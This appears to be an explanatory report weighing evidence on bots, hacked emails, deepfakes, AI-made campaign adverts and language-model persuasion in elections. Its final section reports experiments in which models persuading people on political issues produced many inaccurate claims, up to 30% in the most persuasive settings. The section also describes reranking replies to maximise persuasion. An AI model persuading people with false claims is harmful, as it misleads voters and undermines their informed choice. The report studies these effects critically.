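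The rules for identifying bots could also flag people who were enthusiastic or slept little, but the economists have some evidence that the rules worked. When England and Wales played in the European football championship on 11 June 2016, people tweeted much less about Brexit, while the supposed bots kept tweeting about it as usual. About half of these accounts later disappeared from Twitter or were suspended, compared with about 20% of other accounts.

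About 0.2% of accounts met the definition of a bot, but they posted roughly a tenth of the tweets. After a pro-Leave bot tweeted, pro-Leave people posted about two additional tweets, mostly within a couple of hours. Remain supporters hardly reacted. The pattern persisted when the economists controlled for the number of news stories about the campaign. To interpret it as an effect of bots, they had to assume that people can react to bots within ten minutes but bots do not react to people that quickly. An event missing from the news data could produce the same pattern if it prompted both bots and people to tweet.

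To estimate votes, Gorodnichenko and colleagues first modelled what people would have tweeted without bots. On the day before the referendum, 62.76% of people's tweets that took a side supported Leave, and the model put the figure at 60.69% without bots. They then compared British regions and found that each additional percentage point of support for Leave on Twitter went with 0.54 points more of the vote. Multiplying the two gives their estimate:

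(62.76 − 60.69) × 0.54 ≈ 1.12 percentage points for Leave

In the model for the United States, Trump's share of people's tweets would have been 54.13% without bots, compared with the actual 48.09%. Across states, each additional percentage point of tweets was associated with 0.60 points of the vote, so bots reduced his vote share by an estimated 3.62 points.

This calculation works only if more tweets cause more votes. Local opinion probably explains both a region's pro-Leave tweets and its Leave votes. If a bot prompts a committed Leave supporter to tweet twice as often, the region's tweets change but its votes do not. The British figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from only 12 regions. The slope in the paper's chart is 0.51 with a standard error of 0.50, so the data are consistent with no relationship. Gorodnichenko and colleagues state that the relationship is not causal.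 They put the vote estimates in appendices and do not mention them in the abstract.

There is better evidence that Twitter as a whole affected votes. VoxEU's *How Twitter affected 2016 presidential election* describes a natural experiment based on the platform's early spread through the South by Southwest festival in Texas. In counties with 10% more Twitter users, Trump's vote share was 0.2 points lower. The estimate for bots is 18 times as large, which is hard to believe because bots produced only about a tenth of the tweets.

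### Hacked emails and the news

In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Russia's hackers probably helped Trump by changing what the news media covered. Exposure studies cannot test this argument. The hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and WikiLeaks published them. Reporters covered the emails for weeks, and debate moderators asked Clinton about leaked extracts from her paid speeches. The first of Podesta's emails appeared on 7 October 2016, the same day as a recording in which Trump boasted about groping women, so journalists had damaging material about both candidates to report.

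Jamieson draws on research showing that the news influences which issues voters have in mind when they judge candidates. Her argument also avoids the main weakness of the case against the trolls, which is their limited reach. The average Twitter user in the 2016 panel had 106 posts a day from news organisations and only four from Russian accounts. A stolen email that became a news story could therefore reach far more people than the trolls did, including undecided voters, through sources they already trusted. The effects of Fox News and Russia's NTV make it plausible that changes in news coverage can move votes.

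The hack decided the election only if coverage would have been better for Clinton without it and the difference changed enough votes in three close states. Both are hard to measure because the emails were national news and no group of voters was unaffected. Many voters may also have confused the hacked emails with another major story, Clinton's use of a private email server, which the director of the FBI revived on 28 October. Jamieson's argument is plausible and nobody has refuted it, but it depends on theft and on journalists' decisions, so it is weak evidence about the power of bots or troll accounts.

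### Romania's annulled election

In December 2024 Romania became the first country to overturn an election result because of alleged foreign interference through social media, according to Washington Examiner's *Romania makes history overturning election due to allegations of foreign interference online*. Călin Georgescu, a previously marginal politician critical of the West, had unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the entire election on 6 December. The government scheduled a new one for May 2025, according to Central European Times' *As EU probes TikTok, precedent-setting Romania announces date for election rerun*.

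The main public evidence came from intelligence files that President Klaus Iohannis declassified. The University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* describes an allegation that 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became highly active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been largely dormant. Their posts were apparently coordinated through a Telegram channel. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) adds that the intelligence services put the cost of the campaign at €1 million, none of it declared as campaign spending.

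TikTok later reported that it had found several networks of fake accounts. They included 68 accounts traced to Moldova that targeted Romanians living abroad, according to *TikTok reports massive cheating in Romanian elections; multiple disinformation networks*. This supports the claim that some of the activity was fake, but not necessarily that all 25,000 accounts were, because real supporters can also become very active before an election and coordinate on Telegram.

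All this evidence concerns the accounts, their coordination and their funding. No published study appears to have measured how many voters saw the posts, or compared their votes with those of similar people who didn't see them. Georgescu's surprising success doesn't show what effect the posts had because, as Hersh said of Trump's victory, many other things were happening in the campaign. Georgescu won about 23% of the vote, and the candidates in second and third place each won about 19%. To put him in the runoff, the TikTok campaign would have had to raise his share by up to 4 points.

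An effect that large is more plausible in Romania than in an American general election. Georgescu was an independent in a crowded first round, and many voters knew little about him. Campaigns have persuaded more people under similar conditions, as in Philadelphia's Democratic primary and the 1999 Russian election. But this shows only that a large effect was possible.

JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) reports that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said a court should annul an election because of outside influence only if the influence affected the vote so much that the result no longer reflects what voters wanted. The commission did not assess whether Romania's case met this standard. Its final report reserves annulment for "extraordinary situations", according to Ernst's *Venice Commission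 concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. Undeclared spending may break the law whether or not it changes any votes, which is close to the argument Wylie made about Brexit.

The method researchers used to measure exposure on Twitter in 2016 would not work for TikTok in Romania. TikTok mostly shows people videos its software recommends, often from accounts they do not follow, so a list of followed accounts would miss most of what they saw. The fake accounts may have mattered mainly by making Georgescu's videos look popular, which could lead the software to recommend them to real users. To test this, researchers would need TikTok's records or the viewing histories of a large sample of voters.

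## Deepfakes in experiments and in elections

Deepfakes are easier to test than troll accounts, because researchers can show volunteers a fake video, ask what they believe, and then tell them the truth. In these experiments, some viewers believed the fakes, and some thought less of the politician shown. But in the largest comparison with other formats, a fake video did no more damage than the same lie in a headline. Election records are harder to interpret, but they contain fewer deceptive fakes than people feared before 2024, and nobody has shown that any of those fakes changed a result.

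### Believing a fake and thinking less of its target

A fake video of a politician taking a bribe could convince viewers that the bribe happened, leave them unsure, or make them dislike the politician. These effects don't always go together. A loyal supporter may believe the video and vote for the politician anyway, while an opponent may recognise the fake and still like the politician a little less afterwards.

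Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, tested whether a deepfake deceived viewers or left them uncertain. The deepfake was a 2018 video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, with the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. The 2,005 British participants saw a four-second clip, a longer clip, or the full video, in which Peele reveals that it is fake. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by the insulting name, about 16% of participants said yes and a third said they didn't know. People who saw only a clip were more often unsure than people who saw the full video, but no more likely to say yes.

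Every participant saw some version of the video, so the study can't show how many would have said yes without it. Some may have said yes because they assumed that Obama had insulted Trump at some point. Vaccari and Chadwick also found that participants who were unsure had less trust in news on social media, and concluded that deepfakes reduce trust by creating uncertainty. That conclusion is less secure, because people who already distrusted such news may have been more likely to answer "don't know".

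Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, made a deepfake in which a Dutch Christian Democrat appeared to joke about the crucifixion. People who saw it rated the politician lower than a control group did, but rated his party about the same. Among a small group of Christian participants, whom the joke was most likely to offend, ratings of the party also fell.

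With 278 participants, this experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. If half were in the control group, the margin of error was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study may therefore have missed some damage to the party, and the result for the smaller group is even less certain. Still, the experiment is evidence that a deepfake can change opinions of a politician, at least for a few minutes.

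Neither study shows whether the video did more harm than a newspaper report of the same joke would have done. Barari, Lucas and Munger compared video with other formats in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, a study of more than 5,000 Americans. They invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and presented them as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written report. Nearly half of the people who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened, but about as many believed the audio and the text. The video also lowered people's feelings towards Warren no more than the other formats did.

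This is the most useful of the three results for judging the warnings, because Chesney and Citron's argument depended on video being unusually convincing. But the experiment couldn't measure video's reach, since participants saw whatever the researchers gave them. On social media, a shocking video might attract more viewers than a headline and spread further.

### Newer and more convincing fakes

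The fakes in those studies had flaws that an attentive viewer could notice, such as odd mouth movements. Current fakes are harder to spot. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, when guessing would give 50%. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time.

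More realistic fakes will probably deceive more people, but the comparison by Barari and co-authors is a reason to doubt that persuasion will rise as much. People believed a written report about as often as an imperfect video, even though text has no visual flaws to give it away. The plausibility of the scandal and people's existing views of Warren probably limited belief in both, and better software would not change either of those factors.

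Warning people that a video is a deepfake may not stop it from influencing them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. They warned some participants that the particular video was fake, but many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty. Participants knew nothing else about the person, so the effect may be weaker for a well-known politician. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), however, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that voters who see a politician doing something bad may similarly keep the negative feeling even when they know the advert is synthetic.

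The opposite could also happen if voters punish the campaign that made the fake. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer adverts made by people. However, people's liking for an advert doesn't establish whether it persuades them. To test this, researchers would need to show voters an AI-made version and a filmed version of the same script, and then ask them about the candidates.

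### The liar's dividend

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians gain by dismissing real scandals as fake. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a hypothetical response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The politician either stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, or blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally.

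Both responses raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and raised it more than an apology or silence did. They worked when participants had read about the scandal but were largely ineffective when participants had seen it on video. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

Politicians could thus gain the liar's dividend by calling a written story fake news, which requires no deepfakes, but not by dismissing a video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes were supposed to discredit. However, the experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when most people had seen few convincing fakes. As fakes become common, more people may believe a politician who dismisses a real video. Nate Persily of Stanford, whom Walker also interviewed, considers this a greater danger than voters falling for fakes.

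There is some evidence that people can lose confidence in real video. Barari and co-authors asked participants to tell real political clips from deepfakes. One real clip showed Obama telling the Russian president that he would have more flexibility after his election. About 58% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats judged it authentic. Partisans differed much less over the deepfakes. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real political videos without helping them recognise fake ones.

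Schiff and co-authors tested text and video but not audio, which falls between the two. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that recordings in which he seemed to accuse his own party of corruption were fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World thought one of them was authentic. The state's chief minister moved him to a less powerful ministry within weeks, so the denial did not keep him in his post, though he might have fared worse without it.

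### Counting incidents in the 2024 elections

Experiments show how a fake can affect someone who sees it. To find out how often people used fakes in elections, researchers have relied mainly on lists of incidents. A video is listed only if someone finds it suspicious, a journalist or fact-checker reports it, and a researcher decides that it meets the criteria.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Many of these came from campaigns improving their own material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to read typed messages aloud at meetings with voters, and told them he was using a clone. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters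 to protect themselves from the government.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases, which included four financial scams. A well-known example is the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. It used a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it. Its effect on turnout is unknown. To be deceived, a voter had to believe that the president was calling in person to ask them to stay at home. Biden won the primary easily, although his name was not on the ballot.

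In the US election, "cheap fakes", made without AI, outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one, according to a News Literacy Project count cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. One cheap fake in India cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

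Kapoor and Narayanan predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. Their cost estimates are also for making a single fake, whereas AI reduces costs more when someone needs thousands of slightly different posts in several languages, a use that rarely appears in lists of deepfakes. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. Few had seen many deceptive deepfakes, but they described people using AI to reword messages so that software and readers would not recognise them as copies.

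Other lists give different totals, largely because they count different things.

| Collection | Elections covered | Cases | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, reviewed by Knight First Amendment Institute | Worldwide, 2024 | 78 | Known political uses of AI, including harmless ones |
| German Marshall Fund | Worldwide, 2024 | 133 | Election deepfakes since September 2023 |
| Alan Turing Institute | UK, French and European Parliament, 2024 | 27 | AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes that went viral |
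| International Panel on the Information Environment | 50 countries, 2024 | 215 | Reported uses of generative AI |

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, found 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Its earlier report covered 112 national elections from January 2023 onwards and identified AI-enabled interference in 19. It found no clear sign that the interference had changed a result, judging by the parties' earlier polling. Polls are often wrong by more than half a point, so this check could reveal a 10-point shift but not a half-point one.

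The International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent body of scientists, reached a more worrying conclusion in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). It found incidents in about 80% of the elections it examined and judged that AI had played a harmful role in 69% of the cases. These findings are compatible with the Knight First Amendment Institute review because an election counts towards the 80% if it had a single reported incident, and AI can do harm without anyone intending to deceive voters, as when a chatbot gives them the wrong polling date.

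All of these lists miss fakes that nobody recognised or reported, which is a serious gap because everyone would take the most successful fake for real. Journalists are also less likely to notice fakes in private messages or small local races. Other errors inflate the lists. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video in WIRED's list used a hired actor and no AI, and Daepp and colleagues note that researchers use the word "deepfake" for anything from non-consensual images to all AI-generated content.

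More importantly, an incident list counts a clip with 200 viewers the same as one with 20 million. The researchers who studied Russian posts on Twitter could estimate how many people had those posts in their feeds, but no incident list includes such an estimate. The low totals for 2024 are therefore good evidence against a large number of deceptive deepfakes, but they don't rule out a few influential ones.

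Warnings about deepfakes may also have helped prevent the predicted flood of them. PolitiFact counts 16 American states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. But *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found that American candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI overall, although federal candidates used modestly less. The laws could still have prevented some of the worst fakes, because they mostly cover deceptive content and the study counted all AI content.

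### The Slovak recording

The deepfake most often said to have changed an election is an audio recording that began to spread online two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the 48 hours before an election, which made it harder to respond. Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, then won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%.

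The timing was exactly what Chesney and Citron had feared, but the evidence of an effect is little more than that the recording came before the defeat. To keep Progressive Slovakia from first place by moving its voters to Smer, the recording would have had to switch about 2.5% of all voters. That is roughly one in eight of the people who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia, switching within two days to a party with nearly opposite views. If they had stayed at home or chosen another party instead, about twice as many would have had to leave. Nobody has measured how many of these voters heard the recording.

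Fico's party, Smer, had led most polls that year, and the last polls showed a close race between Smer and Progressive Slovakia, though some accounts treat Fico's win as an upset. Two exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but the recording can't explain why they differed from the result, because the people they questioned had voted after it spread.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that attention to the recording has distracted from better explanations of the result. Many Slovaks distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, and prominent politicians had spread false claims for years. Although his party came first, Fico needed a coalition to govern, and the third-placed party, Hlas, could have chosen different partners. The recording may have cost Progressive Slovakia some votes, but there is no good reason to think it decided the election.

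### AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms

In 2024 most known cases were unpaid posts, but by the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were paying to run AI-made adverts on television and online. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), a report from a university group that tracks political advertising, identified at least $19.7 million of spending on such adverts by late May. By early September the total was just under $80 million, for 164 adverts. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 adverts by mid-October.

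After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that total, citing the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the adverts came from Republican-aligned groups. The total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, mostly because campaigns had spent so little in 2024 (the ratio implies about $60,000). AI-generated adverts still accounted for less than 3% of advertising spending, based on Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which put all advertising for the cycle at over $7 billion by late October.

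The true share is higher, because the researchers could count only adverts they recognised. They looked for disclaimers and other signs of AI, and followed news reports (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). In September, 69% of the adverts they had found carried no disclaimer. Those adverts received 78% of the money, which is about 60% more per advert than those with disclaimers received. Adverts without disclaimers are harder to find, so 69% is probably too low. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to inconsistent state laws.

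Most of these adverts were unlike the deepfakes in the early warnings. Daepp and colleagues classify AI-made images of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the image promotes or attacks its subject. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos 2026) describes obvious, promotional examples from California. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, appeared as a gladiator. Voters were unlikely to think either scene had happened. The adverts worked like cartoons, by making a candidate look heroic or an opponent look ridiculous.

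An image can also look real without deceiving anyone about what happened. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, describes an advert that showed the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown as a guest who won't leave a birthday party. His figure was lifelike, but the scene was plainly a joke about his attempt to return to the Senate. The group Citizens for Sanity made six adverts about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact reports that in one of them he seems to proclaim that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past. Viewers might recognise this as satire and still be misled about what Talarico had said.

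An advert by Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, came closer to the deepfakes that people had feared. According to Walker, a realistic AI version of Talarico delivered statements based on his real remarks, with some wording changed and some context missing. Campaigns have long quoted opponents misleadingly, but viewers of this advert could think they had watched Talarico say those exact words. Campaigns also dispute which adverts count as satire. When Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate a Republican advert for lacking a label, the Republican candidate said it was satire.

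Before the vote, strategists disagreed about how well such adverts worked. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that strategists and experts thought the adverts appeared effective. Democrats expected them to backfire. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were using the adverts to portray Republicans as a party that doesn't care about the truth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to let Talarico's real quotations speak for themselves. In a survey of campaign consultants, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* found that only 15% considered generating creative content a valuable use of AI.

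None of these accounts included a measured effect on voters. Consultants who sell AI-made adverts have a reason to praise them, as Alexander Nix had a reason to praise psychographics. Democrats who had chosen not to use such adverts also had a reason to predict a backlash.

The Republicans' defeat in November is weak evidence that the Democrats were right about the adverts, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. In mid-April, when campaigns had spent only a small part of the eventual $187 million, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) already described the Republican majorities in Congress as imperilled. It also reported that few Democrats were using AI in their adverts. Comparing candidates who used AI-made adverts with those who didn't therefore mostly means comparing Republicans with Democrats in a bad year for Republicans.

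Comparing candidates within one party would help, but other differences would remain. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran detection software on text and images from the websites, emails and social media posts of 12,977 candidates who stood from 2023 to 2025. They found that challengers used significantly more AI than incumbents. Challengers usually lose, so AI would appear to reduce a candidate's votes even if it had no effect. Detection software also makes mistakes, as Botometer did with bots. If it makes more mistakes on one group's style, it will distort the comparison further.

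The effect of using AI is also only the difference between what an AI-made advert achieves and what an ordinary one would have achieved for the same money. In the 2016 experiments by Coppock and co-authors, a presidential advert moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 points immediately after people watched it. The campaign would gain another 0.7 points among viewers if AI doubled that effect, and lose the same amount if AI made the adverts useless. Neither change would be visible in a national result that also depended on the economy, the president's popularity and $7 billion of other advertising.

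AI might make a larger difference by making adverts cheaper to produce. Shuham notes that campaigns can now make lifelike adverts quickly and cheaply. A candidate for local office who could never afford a film crew can have a professional-looking advert, and a large campaign can test dozens of versions and keep the best. Those gains would come from more and better-chosen adverts and wouldn't require deception.

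### Fraud and sexual abuse

Warnings about deepfakes outside politics have proved more accurate. Chesney and Citron expected people to use deepfakes for extortion, fraud and sexual humiliation as well as in elections. In 2019, when politicians were worrying about fake speeches, the company Deeptrace searched for deepfake videos online and found 14,678, of which 96% were pornographic. The pornographic videos showed almost only women, without their consent.

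The problem has grown as the software has improved. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Like counts of election fakes, these figures include only the videos that somebody found, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Deepfake fraud has caused some very large individual losses. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

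These harms require fewer steps than changing an election result. A fraudster has to deceive one person for an hour, and no opponent is arguing with the victim during that time. A fake sexual image can harm its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake.

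## Survey experiments with language models

Unlike a targeted advert or a deepfake, a language model can respond to a person's objections. In the largest survey experiment to test this ability, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people's views on political issues by around 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Models have also persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Language models are therefore the first of the feared tools to show large effects under controlled conditions.

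### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers recruit and pay adults through a survey platform. Each participant rates how much they agree with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns some participants to exchange typed messages with a model instructed to argue for the statement. Afterwards, they rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings but has no conversation, or has one about something unrelated.

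Researchers need the control group because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. If average agreement rises from 50 to 61 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the model's effect is 10 points. These are points on a rating scale, not the share of people who changed sides, though researchers often call them percentage points.

### What makes a model persuasive

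*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and reports 76,977 UK participants across three experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. The larger figure probably counts people once for each experiment they joined.

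Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the model, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 message, which people were paid to read, moved them by 6.9 points, about two thirds as much as the conversation did.

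Hackenburg and colleagues then measured what made some conversations more persuasive than others. The table gives effects in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
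| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (companies' own models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The projection for computing power comes from a trend across 17 models. Among models that companies themselves had prepared for release, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, so the projection is a weak guide to future commercial models.

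Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text, made more difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the researchers attribute the 3.5-point gap between them to post-training, though OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a participant's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so a company's safeguards on its own chatbot would not stop a campaign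 from using this method.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.6. This estimate is far more precise than those from the earlier tailoring studies. The models had each participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, and in some experiments nine further facts, such as age and party.

### Facts, true and false

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, all worked less well. Human canvassers have used deep canvassing to change attitudes durably, but in this study both it and moral appeals did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

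The researchers measured information density, defined as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But they randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also write more or sound more expert, and either could explain some of the gain.

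A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts. They estimated that the most persuasive settings combined moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but 30% of the claims made with these settings were inaccurate.

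False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of true ones and starts inventing others.

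### Candidates and conspiracy theories

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether language models could change voters' preferences between candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported one of them. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

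Two months before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

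That comparison makes the chatbots look more persuasive than they generally were, because it uses only the more successful of the two American models and the voters whose views had the most room to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the general effect in the United States at 2 to 3 points. The adverts that Coppock and co-authors tested in 2016 improved candidates' ratings by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. By this rough measure, a conversation was about twice as effective as an advert.

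The American effect was probably smaller because voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters had no party label to rely on. Canvassers have had more success in primaries than in general elections for similar reasons.

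When Lin and colleagues prevented a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to be factual.

Models can also weaken beliefs that many people consider immune to argument. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and that the reduction was still there two months later. A 20% reduction would lower a belief rated 80 out of 100 to 64. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a well-informed person would have done as well.

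Waldron describes a later study in which the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments therefore seem to have mattered more than any special trust in AI. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Other researchers have instead used models to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

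### Models against expert persuaders

Unlike the studies above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled people. In its four experiments, participants had 18,978 conversations with either a model or a person, without being told which. The first three experiments covered 10 British policy questions.

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to provide information.

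| Persuader | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random survey participants | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
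| Models | Written instructions | About 12.9 |

The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The researchers estimated the effect of each debater and survey participant separately, and no one's estimate was above the models' average.

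The coaching tool let debaters talk to the model that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the model would have written in their place. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about a point, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then limited the models to about the same reply length and speed as the debaters. Without these limits, a model wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With them, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points, and the difference between the models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

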